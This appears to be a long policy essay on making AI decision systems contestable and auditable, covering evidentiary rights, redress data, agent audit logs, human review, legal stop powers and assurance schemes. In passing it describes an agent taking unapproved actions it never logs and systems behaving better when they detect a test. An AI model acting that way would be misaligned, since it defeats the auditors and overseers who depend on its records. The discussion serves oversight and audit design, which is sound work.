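If an audit finds that a hiring system selects men and women at nearly equal rates, a rejected woman learns nothing from that about her own application. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) makes this point about bias audits such as those New York City requires. An explanation does not solve the problem either, because someone told that her risk score was 0.73 still cannot tell whether that score was right.

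Stewart lists five points at which a challenge to a decision can fail. The person may get no reason for it, or a reason that nobody outside the organisation can check. There may be nowhere to take the evidence, or no standard for deciding who is right. Finally, the person may win but nothing changes. Stewart argues that regulation has concentrated on the first problem, and proposes evidentiary rights to address the second. These would let people verify the data used about them, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test whether different data would change the result.

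In Stewart's example, an AI screening system rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, because she scores 0.42 and the cut-off is 0.60. She starts by checking what the system recorded about her. To extend Stewart's example, suppose the system misread the end date of her last job. The employer corrects the date and runs the application again. Her score rises to 0.47, which is still below the cut-off, so she would have missed the interview even without the error.

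She then asks how comparable applicants fared. Suppose that, among applicants with similar qualifications, 12 of 20 who graduated after 2005 passed the screen, compared with 3 of 20 who graduated before 1995. She would then have reason to suspect her age counted against her, though the two groups may differ in other ways, such as recent training.

For the tests, she changes one detail of the original application at a time. These are Stewart's figures:

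| Change to the application | New score | Clears 0.60? |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 | Yes |
| "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" | 0.58 | No |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 | Yes |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 | Yes |

The graduation year is her best evidence, because it has little to do with skill and reveals her age. The new name alone would not have got her an interview, but Stewart would also allow an appeal when a change moves an applicant by more than 15 percentile points. The last two rows are weaker evidence than Stewart suggests. Spring Boot and REST are different technologies from J2EE and SOAP, and full-stack work is also different, so an employer might have good reason to score them differently.

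Under the proposal, a large shift gives Maria grounds for an appeal, though it does not prove discrimination. In the appeal, the employer must justify the difference, and if it cannot, she gets relief. Someone else may have the job by then, but the employer could still interview her for the next vacancy or compensate her. To prevent a repeat, it would have to stop the system from using graduation year as a stand-in for age.

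Stewart supports the argument with 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. Among those that reached an outcome, 101 of 109 succeeded when the people bringing them had access to evidence, compared with 1 of 11 when they did not. In four of the cases without access, the organisation had given a detailed explanation, and all four failed. Six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because US law shields platforms from liability.

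Stewart acknowledges that these figures do not show that access causes success. Lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove, and courts may grant disclosure more readily when a case looks strong. Stewart also coded every case alone and, when in doubt, recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Such a claim is also a sign of a strong case, so the coding itself may link access to success. The paper counts a dispute over LinkedIn's salary estimates as having access in its discussion but as having none in its list of cases. The argument from fairness is more persuasive than the numbers. It is unfair for a challenge to fail because the person could not get any evidence, rather than because the evidence was against the challenge, and this now happens in some cases.

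People who present evidence against a decision also need someone to respond to it. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on how to build systems that people can contest. According to some of this research, contesting a decision requires an exchange of arguments about the particular case, including how the system reached the decision and why it was justified. A reviewer who only confirms the score offers no such exchange. An auditor can test the review process by submitting applications with known errors, challenging the results, and recording how many errors the reviewers find, how long they take and whether the outcome changes.

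### Rights under EU law

EU law already grants part of what Maria needs. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as it stood in February 2025, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself provide safeguards.

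Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on its meaning is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information indicating that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that she needed her own data, the formula, and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert said that to verify all this, she also needed a list of scores that the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

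The Court of Justice held that she had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could also be appropriate to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that invokes trade secrets or other people's data must hand the disputed material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

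The ruling therefore gives good support for checking inputs, but a person may see comparable cases only as far as a regulator or court allows. The company can choose which variations to describe when it reports re-runs. Stewart's proposal differs most from the ruling on re-runs, because the affected person would choose what to vary and could test a detail the company would rather not mention.

The EU AI Act covers decisions in which a person has the final say. Under Article 26(11), deployers of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, must tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Under *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person has a right to an explanation when a deployer takes a decision based on such a system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant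 effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, is subject to exceptions in other EU or national law, and applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

Article 86 would help Maria even if a recruiter made the final choice, but it gives her no right to contest the decision or have it corrected. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for these systems until December 2027.

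All these rights depend on a decision about the person. A chatbot's user has no such decision to contest, so the nearest equivalent to a challenge is a way to report a harmful conversation to a staff member who can act on it. Correction would include contacting that user, and others who received the same advice, while there is still time to help them.

### What happens after harm

Research on past incidents suggests that repair is rare. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines the responses to 1,060 incidents in a public repository of harms involving AI. It sorts the responses by purpose, and one incident could fall under several purposes.

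| Purpose | Share of incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 54% | Public outcry, company statements |
| Attribution | 47% | Investigations, lawsuits |
| Remedy | 15% | Fines, compensation |
| Reform | 28% | Redesign, product removal, changes in law |

The figure for remedy overstates what affected people received, because it includes fines and other penalties. Compensation, which goes to the people harmed, appeared in only 65 incidents, or about 6%. In one of them, a background-check company and its subsidiary paid $10.5 million to people affected by inaccurate reports. The figure for acknowledgement is also inflated, because it includes company statements that deny fault. Affected users appeared mostly as people who complained publicly or sued, and almost never as people with a say in the remedy.

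The repository draws mainly on news reports, so it misses private settlements and quiet corrections. It also contains incidents with no identifiable victim to compensate. Xiao and colleagues used a language model to classify the responses, and it agreed with human coders on 87% of actions in a sample of 200. The figure for a category as small as 6% could therefore be considerably off, but the gap between statements and compensation is too large for such errors to explain easily.

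A list of upheld complaints is therefore better evidence of correction than an organisation's announcement that it has fixed a problem, which an auditor cannot rely on. The list needs to show what each person got back, how long it took, whether the organisation looked for others with the same problem, and whether the fault recurred.

### Cost, secrecy, gaming and unequal burdens

Organisations may object that they cannot afford to let everyone test every decision. Stewart expects few people to ask, since the 200 million Americans with credit file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, and estimates that testing infrastructure would cost a single-digit percentage of what deployment costs. Reviewing the results may cost more. If 4% of 1,000 rejected applicants each request 12 standard tests, the employer runs 480 tests. Stewart estimates that about 40% of tests would trigger a review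 if the threshold were a shift of 10 percentile points, and about 8% if it were 20. The employer would then conduct 192 reviews at the lower threshold or 38 at the higher one, so much of the cost depends on the threshold the regulator sets.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection. Maria's tests return scores and rankings without revealing how the model works or its training data. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling provides a procedure for handling material that is actually a trade secret.

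Gaming is a more serious worry, because applicants might use the tests to learn which words raise a score. Stewart would allow 50 tests per decision, too few for one person to map a complex system, and would route challenges to fraud detection through licensed representatives. A hundred applicants who pooled their results would have 5,000 tests, and Stewart rates that risk as medium to high. But if applicants can raise a score by rewording the same experience, the score was a poor measure of their ability, and the employer would struggle to justify using it. Employers can cheat too, by making a system behave better when it detects a test. To counter this, Stewart proposes that regulators test systems unannounced, with variations the employer does not expect.

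The hardest objection is that individual rights burden the people least able to use them, and Stewart's own cases support it. Government agencies had access to evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, while people with a private lawyer or no lawyer lacked it in 9 of 32. Stewart proposes standard tests that run on request, reports in plain language and publicly funded help, but concedes that most people may still need a professional. The capability approach predicts this, since a formal right is only one of the things a person needs to be able to act.

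An auditor can measure the problem by comparing who receives adverse decisions, who challenges them and who succeeds. If people with limited English make up 30% of rejected applicants and 5% of challengers, the appeals process is probably failing them, even if it treats the people who use it well. The organisation can also rely less on complaints to correct errors. Once Maria has shown that graduation year affects scores, the employer should re-score every applicant the fault may have harmed, including those who never complained. It can do that only if it has kept their applications and the version of the model that scored them.

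## The case for auditing records, human oversight and the ability to stop

An employer that has deleted its applicants' files cannot re-score the applicants, even if it wants to correct a mistake. Those who put control first generalise from such cases, arguing that an auditor cannot verify any other capacity unless someone can reconstruct what the system did and someone can step in to change it. *Auditable Agents* takes this position on AI agents, arguing that no agent system can be accountable unless it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to show whether it complied with policy and who was responsible.

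Auditors do not need records of real use to test every capacity. For example, they can test a hiring system for stability before launch by using invented applications. But such a test shows only what the system can do, so an auditor still needs a record to find out what it did to a particular applicant.

### One rejection in five dimensions

Suppose an AI agent handled the application from Maria, the engineer whose score of 0.42 fell short of the 0.60 cut-off. The agent opened her file and sent her full CV to a scoring tool, which failed three times because the CV was too long. The agent then sent only the first page, and the tool returned 0.42. A recruiter approved the rejection, and the agent emailed Maria. These seven actions fall into five phases: intake, failed attempts, scoring, review and notification.

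The employer's log omits the three failed attempts. Each entry should contain the input, the output, the time and the software version, but the scoring entry has only the score and the time. The employer also requires that a person approve each rejection before the email goes out, that the email mention AI, that the tool be the approved version, and that the tool receive the whole application.

*Auditable Agents* gives each of its five dimensions one metric for whether evidence exists and one for its quality. Maria's log would produce these results:

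| Dimension | Does the evidence exist? | How good is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | 4 of 7 actions appear | Entries keep 87.5% of the necessary details on average |
| Lifecycle coverage | 4 of 5 phases appear | The gap is 3 actions long |
| Policy checkability | The log settles 2 of 4 rules | Delay between a breach and its detection: no figure, since the log reveals no breach |
| Responsibility attribution | 3 of 7 actions trace back to the person who started them | The log recovers 0.9 links per action, out of a possible 2.4 |
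| Evidence integrity | None, because staff can edit the log | Time needed to verify the log: no figure, since there is nothing to verify |

Despite the 87.5% figure, the two missing details matter most to Maria. The employer broke its rule about whole applications, but nobody can establish that from the log. *Auditable Agents* proves more generally that if a log's design omits a field, no rule that depends on that field can be checked, however many events the log contains. For the links in the fourth row, a complete chain for the score would run from the tool to the agent to the recruiter who started the run, but the log records only the tool.

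Seven of the ten metrics have thresholds that an organisation has to pass. The other three (detection delay, chain length and verification time) only help with diagnosis. The framework includes no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and its developers have not yet run a complete audit of a deployed system.

The researchers have evidence that good records take little time to make and are hard to recreate. A control layer that checks and signs each action before it happens added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. They also tested a way to work out afterwards which of several agents had written each part of a text, using statistical signals hidden in the wording. With all agent names removed, this method identified the right agent only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, though other methods did so at most about 4% of the time. The researchers built the tools they tested, so independent results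 would be more convincing.

### Why a missing record makes a claim undecidable

An auditor should count the two unsettled rules in Maria's case as neither broken nor kept, for reasons Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. They extend the framework to claims about many actions, such as "a recruiter approves every rejection". Before looking at any record, the auditor specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle the claim, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

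The claim is "contradicted" if the records show even one violation. It is "supported" only if the records capture every action and every action complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

Their worked example is an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm claims that a person approves every such email. The agent logs what it sends, a separate server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. For one email, a user clicked to confirm in the agent's chat window, but the server's log is complete and contains no approval, which contradicts the claim. For another, the firm lost the hour of the server's log that covered it while moving its storage. No record of an approval survives, but someone may have approved the email, so it would be wrong to report a violation.

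An undecidable verdict must still have consequences for the organisation, which would otherwise have an incentive to lose logs. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log as a separate fault. An audit of capacities can go further, because the organisation has to show that it has each capacity. If its claim to have one is undecidable, it has not shown this, and the auditor can fail it without alleging a breach.

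A log can also be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. In the same example, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and contains three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. Signatures and hash chains protect only the entries that were written, so they cannot reveal that an email was never logged.

Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot tell from an agent's own log alone whether the agent took only approved actions. They compare two possible histories. In one, the agent takes two approved actions and logs both. In the other, it also takes an unapproved action and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict on both histories, and a verdict that the agent took only approved actions would be wrong for the second. The auditor therefore needs a record that the agent does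 not write. In an experiment they cite, a hash chain over an agent's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28. An employer could compare its agent's log with the mail server's. If the server sent 1,000 rejections and the agent's log contains 980, the employer would need to investigate the other 20.

### What evidence and decision records need

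Even a complete record may not show whether a system helps. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy, but only the first can defend continuing to use it. That hospital introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logs clinicians' overrides, monitors for drift and keeps an audit trail. The second let clinicians use the model as they liked and has only the accuracy figure.

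Srivastava and Sah ask for six properties:

- *Observability*: someone can observe the relevant outcomes.
- *Attributability*: someone can separate the system's contribution from other causes.
- *Intervenability*: the organisation can change, disable or roll back the system.
- *Verifiability*: an independent party can check the evidence and repeat the analysis.
- *Calibration*: claims made with 95% confidence turn out right about 95% of the time.
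- *Temporal validity*: the evidence still applies to today's system and users.

Observability and verifiability overlap with the dimensions of *Auditable Agents*. Attributability sounds like one of them, but it concerns what caused an outcome rather than who was responsible for an action. Intervenability links evidence to control, because an employer that cannot switch the system off for some vacancies cannot easily compare results with and without it. The framework does not specify how to combine the six properties or how much of each is enough, so it works better as a checklist than as a measure.

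According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), the record of a single decision must be true. Someone who has only that record and the items it cites should also be able to explain the decision, know what it may be relied on for, repeat it or see why it can't be repeated, and challenge it.

To serve those purposes, the record has to show who claimed what, why the matter was still open, what material the decision rested on, who decided, and which rule they applied and how. It also has to include the result, what it covers and for how long, what it does not establish, and what must stay true for it to hold. Finally, it has to show whether anyone can repeat the decision, and where and on what grounds someone can challenge it. Maria's record, for example, should show that she fell below the cut-off for one job under one version of the software. Otherwise a later recruiter may read "rejected"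 as "unqualified".

Brandes applied these ten questions to the notices that online platforms file in a public EU database when they restrict someone's content or account. The official format fully covers four of the questions, partly covers two and omits four, including how to challenge the decision. In a sample of 25 notices, only two used free text to address any of the four omitted questions. A language model graded the notices and Brandes checked its grades, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

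Automated format checks cannot close this gap. The format check that Brandes tested accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and challenge route were all empty, and a false record can pass every automated check. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues who changed the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

### Reviewing an output or merely approving it

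*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, a person must have the right information, notice what matters in it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person needs authority, skill, willingness and an action that will work in time. A recruiter who sees only "0.42" and a button marked "approve" doesn't have enough information to judge whether to approve.

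This difference has legal consequences in the UK. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it, and that rubber-stamping does not count as meaningful involvement.

A record of approvals cannot show which kind of review took place, because a recruiter who approves 200 rejections with one click still leaves a complete and verifiable trail. The auditor should also check that a reviewer's refusal stops the system, because *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a review step that can record a refusal and still let the system go ahead.

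The override rate, the share of a system's decisions that reviewers reverse, doesn't show whether those reversals correct errors or add them. Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and two reviewers each reverse 50 of the 1,000. The first reverses 40 wrong decisions and 10 right ones, which leaves 20 errors. The second reverses decisions at random, about 3 wrong ones and 47 right ones, which leaves about 94 errors. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the second has nearly doubled the number of errors.

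*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. But a high override rate doesn't prove that the review is good. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who apparently made more exceptions to a hiring test also made worse hires on average.

*Seeded errors.* An auditor can tell these two reviewers apart by planting known errors, which can also test an appeals process. The auditor puts the errors in outputs about invented applicants, so that no real person loses an interview, and counts both the errors each reviewer catches and the correct outputs each one reverses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which shows how often they disagree with it and makes it harder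 to simply go along with it.

A recruiter who has to review 200 applications in a seven-hour day has 126 seconds for each. If a competent recruiter needs six minutes to assess an application unaided, the employer has made real review impossible, even if its policy requires it.

Evidence that a reviewer has authority consists of cases in which the reviewer's reversal changed the outcome and brought no penalty. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* proposes combining figures such as override rates with a close reading of individual cases.

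Experiments give good reason to treat a reviewer's assurance of having looked carefully as weak evidence, and to insist on planted errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent on six tasks, some with an obvious defect, some with a silent one and some with none. The researchers measured separately how well participants thought they had checked the work, what they did to check it, and whether they dealt with the defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a 36-person study of this kind, in which people were confident but missed silent defects because their generic checks could not expose them.

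These participants were checking code, but related evidence comes from hiring. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes earlier research in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, yet performed worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI. The researchers called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If better software makes reviewers less attentive, an employer should repeat the seeded-error test after every upgrade.

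Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

A chatbot's replies usually reach people before anyone can review them. Its overseers, such as clinicians who monitor conversations, mostly act afterwards, so their control depends heavily on being able to stop the chatbot.

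### Legal duties to stop a system

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, studied 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found that nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80%. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

In 632 of the incidents without a stop, one was possible but nobody had provided for it, and in 506 of these the missing element was legal or institutional authority. For example, US courts kept using COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, because no institution existed to suspend it. The figure of 506 is uncertain because the two language models that did the first round of coding agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, and because Perez's rules counted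 deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. For physical harms, the missing element was usually technology (51 of 64 cases). Chatbots and other conversational systems account for 18 of those 51, mostly through self-harm or medical advice.

Perez also surveyed 40 instruments that govern AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain binding stop provisions, and all seven are laws:

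| Law | Main stop provisions | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers must build a means of stopping into high-risk systems; deployers must suspend use if they have reason to think a system poses a risk | Applies from December 2027 to the listed uses in hiring, credit and benefits |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Heads of central agencies can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body; the recipient must comply unless it has good cause | Provision dates from 2020 |
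| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister can order a company to cease breaching its safety duties | In force since January 2026 |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; authorities can require suspension or recall | In force since March 2026 |
| China, measures on generative AI | Providers must stop generating and transmitting illegal content; regulators can suspend the service | In force since August 2023 |
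| China, measures on human-like AI | Providers must limit or stop a service if they discover a major security threat; regulators can order it to stop | In force since July 2026 |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the system's disclosure of AI-generated content | In force since August 2026 |

Only the EU Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other laws apply to a service or to someone's use of it. Even under the EU Act, the stop button is for the deployer's staff. Public authorities cannot press it, but they can have systems and models withdrawn from the market.

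Twelve US states require operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. None requires operators to end the conversation. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not become law, would have stopped the chatbot from generating conversation after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed it.

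Stopping a system can itself do harm. A chatbot that goes silent during a crisis may leave its user worse off, and an abrupt halt to benefit assessments may delay payments. Perez found that none of the seven laws fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart. An auditor can fill some of this gap with a drill in which an authorized person stops the system. The auditor measures how long the stop takes and checks whether connected services keep running and what users receive instead.

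### Privacy and blame

Full logs of mental-health conversations would expose some of the most sensitive things people write and attract thieves, litigants and curious employees. *Auditable Agents* treats privacy as a constraint on the design of records and suggests selective recording, redaction and encryption, but concedes that it has not established which of these leave the evidence good enough for an audit. Zhao and colleagues propose that the independent record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on who can read it and for how long.

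For some claims, such as that a recruiter approved a particular document, a digital fingerprint of the document is enough evidence. But an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot mishandled a disclosure of suicidal thoughts needs the text of the conversation. If a provider kept full text only for conversations that its software flagged, auditors could not check for failures the software missed. Keeping a random sample as well, with users' consent and early deletion, would reduce that problem, though people who refuse consent may differ from those who give it. Losing some evidence to protect privacy is reasonable here, provided the auditors state which claims they can no longer settle.

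The other objection is that human review becomes a formality that mainly shifts blame. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight", and *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns of arrangements that give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The problem may be common. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, in 2022 Ben Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them.

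This is a strong objection to accepting a reviewer's signature as evidence, but a much weaker one to testing what the reviewer can do. If reviewers miss most planted errors or have no time to read the cases, the auditor should treat the decisions as automated and require the safeguards for automated decisions. Adding a second reviewer may not help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* found in its hiring case that two designated overseers might each leave the problem to the other. The record of responsibility should include both the recruiter who clicked "approve" and the manager who assigned 200 cases a day.

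## The case for existing assurance schemes, and what each leaves uncovered

An employer that screens applicants with AI may already have an AI policy, a risk register, training records for its recruiters and a technical file from the software's provider. Organisations prepare these documents for certifiers, regulators and customers. Supporters of existing schemes argue that an audit should start from this evidence and add only what is missing, because an entirely new audit would collect much of it again and have no legal force of its own.

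In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) argues for applying the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's risk framework and the EU AI Act together, with one set of controls and one body of evidence. Companies often run them as separate projects. The security team pursues the ISO certificate, the engineers adopt NIST's guidance and the lawyers read the Act, and each group keeps its own inventory of systems and list of risks. Dhiman acknowledges that no field study has yet tested the combined design.

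### Comparability, change and legal force

If an employer is choosing between two suppliers of hiring software, and each has commissioned an audit to its own criteria, the two reports may have little in common. Two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, by contrast, rest on the same clauses and the same list of 38 controls. They let the employer compare the suppliers' procedures but may reveal little about their products. Each supplier sets its own limits, so both could hold the certificate even if one tolerated a flip rate of 1% and the other 10%.

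Existing schemes also cope better with change. An audit of one configuration of a hiring system may be out of date after the next update. A certification body examines how the organisation handles updates, and typically returns every year during the certificate's three-year life. Under the EU AI Act, a provider has to repeat its conformity assessment after a substantial modification, unless the system keeps learning in use and the provider planned for the change in the original assessment.

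Some schemes are also legally binding. A company can ignore an unfavourable audit report, but once the EU duties apply, a provider that skips the conformity assessment cannot lawfully sell its hiring system in the EU. Canada's federal departments already have to assess the impact of their automated decision systems. This advantage is smaller than it looked in 2024, because the EU has since postponed its duties and Colorado has repealed a law that would have required risk programmes and impact assessments.

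### ISO/IEC 42001 certification

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must assess its AI risks and, where a system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society, assess that impact too. It must also decide which of the standard's 38 controls apply and justify any it leaves out. An accredited certification body then reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records.

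The resulting evidence shows that the organisation has procedures and follows them. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for a hiring score and no maximum flip rate. Dhiman explains that it governs the organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable or high risk to context, contract or law. The organisation also chooses the scope of its management system, so a certificate that covers a firm's product development may not cover its recruitment. Readers can check the scope statement to see what a certificate covers before relying on it.

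### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance, and nobody can be certified against it. It has four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. Under *map*, the organisation works out a system's context and whom the system could affect. Under *measure*, it tests the system and tracks the results, and under *manage*, it acts on the risks it finds.

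The content of this guidance is closer to the six capacities than that of ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation that follows it in full will show that a system is valid and reliable for its intended use, and will give affected people a way to report problems and appeal outcomes. But no outside body checks any of this, and the organisation chooses what evidence to produce.

NIST is also revising version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's web page, and has not yet published a replacement. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework lists being fair, with harmful bias managed, as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The instruction doesn't mention fairness by name, so that characteristic may remain, but an auditor who uses the framework should record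 which version they used.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has lost some legal weight. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have let a company defend itself by showing that it followed the framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The law that replaced it contains no such defence.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a provider to complete a conformity assessment before it puts a high-risk system on the EU market. The assessment covers the Act's requirements for the system, including risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security.

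For most high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, education, credit and public benefits, the provider assesses the system itself, and no outside body has to review it first. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. Biometric systems are the main exception, since their providers need an outside body unless they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment that law requires.

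This process yields stronger evidence than a management certificate, because the provider has to test the system against measures and thresholds it set in advance and declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Regulators can demand the technical file, but rejected applicants can't, and employers usually see only the instructions.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment agreed in May 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, the provider of a hiring system has no duty under the Act to carry out the assessment. Dhiman describes the kinds of demands the Act makes as stable, but their timing as volatile. Dhiman also reports that critics think the Act relies too heavily on procedure and too little on continuing checks of substance.

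Dhiman stresses that voluntary certification, such as ISO/IEC 42001, is not interchangeable with legal conformity, because certification concerns an organisation's management, while legal conformity concerns a particular system.

### Impact assessments

In an impact assessment, an organisation works out whom a system could harm and what it will do about the risk, usually before launch. The EU AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. It then notifies the regulator of the results.

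The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that screens job applicants with AI must do the assessment, but a private employer outside these groups that uses the same software does not have to.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying out and recording an impact assessment. It sets no requirements, but an organisation can use it to meet ISO/IEC 42001's requirement to assess impacts.

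Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments complete and publish under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines safeguards such as how much peer review is required and whether a person must make the final decision.

Under the scoring in place in 2025, a department's own answers can lower the level assigned to its system. A score of 55% puts a system at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation, the tool applies a 15% deduction and the system drops to Level II, where it may decide without a person. The department earns those points by describing its measures, and the questionnaire does not test whether they work. Beyond the questionnaire, the directive requires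 departments, among other things, to test their data for unintended bias before launch and to tell people how they can challenge a decision.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The idea comes from safety engineering. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal the Alan Turing Institute prepared for the Council of Europe, adapts it for AI. Its four-part procedure starts with a risk questionnaire, which automatically generates a report on what the project team should examine more closely. The team also identifies and involves the people the system could affect, works with them to assess its impact on their rights, and writes the assurance case.

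To write the case, the team sets goals such as safety or fairness and decides which properties the system needs to meet them. It then works to give the system those properties and collects evidence of what it did. For the hiring system, the team might claim that recruiters catch wrong scores before the rejection emails go out. It could support this with certificates showing that all 12 recruiters attended a course, or with a test in which they caught 41 of 50 planted errors. Both are evidence of an action, but the certificates show only that the training took place.

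The format makes that weakness easy to see because it puts each piece of evidence next to the claim it is meant to support. In an ordinary compliance file, the training certificates would be filed separately, and nobody would have to say what they prove. But the team writes the argument for its own system, so it has an incentive to stop looking for gaps once the argument seems complete.

### Colorado's replacement law

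Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law omits the old one's compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. It does require companies to tell people more about decisions that go against them.

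The law covers technology whose output affects a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services, and is more than a trivial factor in it. Its main requirements are these:

- *Developers* must give deployers documentation on intended uses, training data, known limitations, monitoring and human review, and notify them of material updates.
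- *Deployers* must give notice before using the technology. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, they must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and explain the person's rights and how to get more information.
- *On request*, the deployer must tell the person how to get wrong personal data corrected, and must offer human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".
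- *Both* must keep records for at least three years to show that they complied.

The definition of human review requires the reviewer to have training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

The duty to correct data is much weaker. It covers factual data and expressly excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a company will often get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 to implement the law in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

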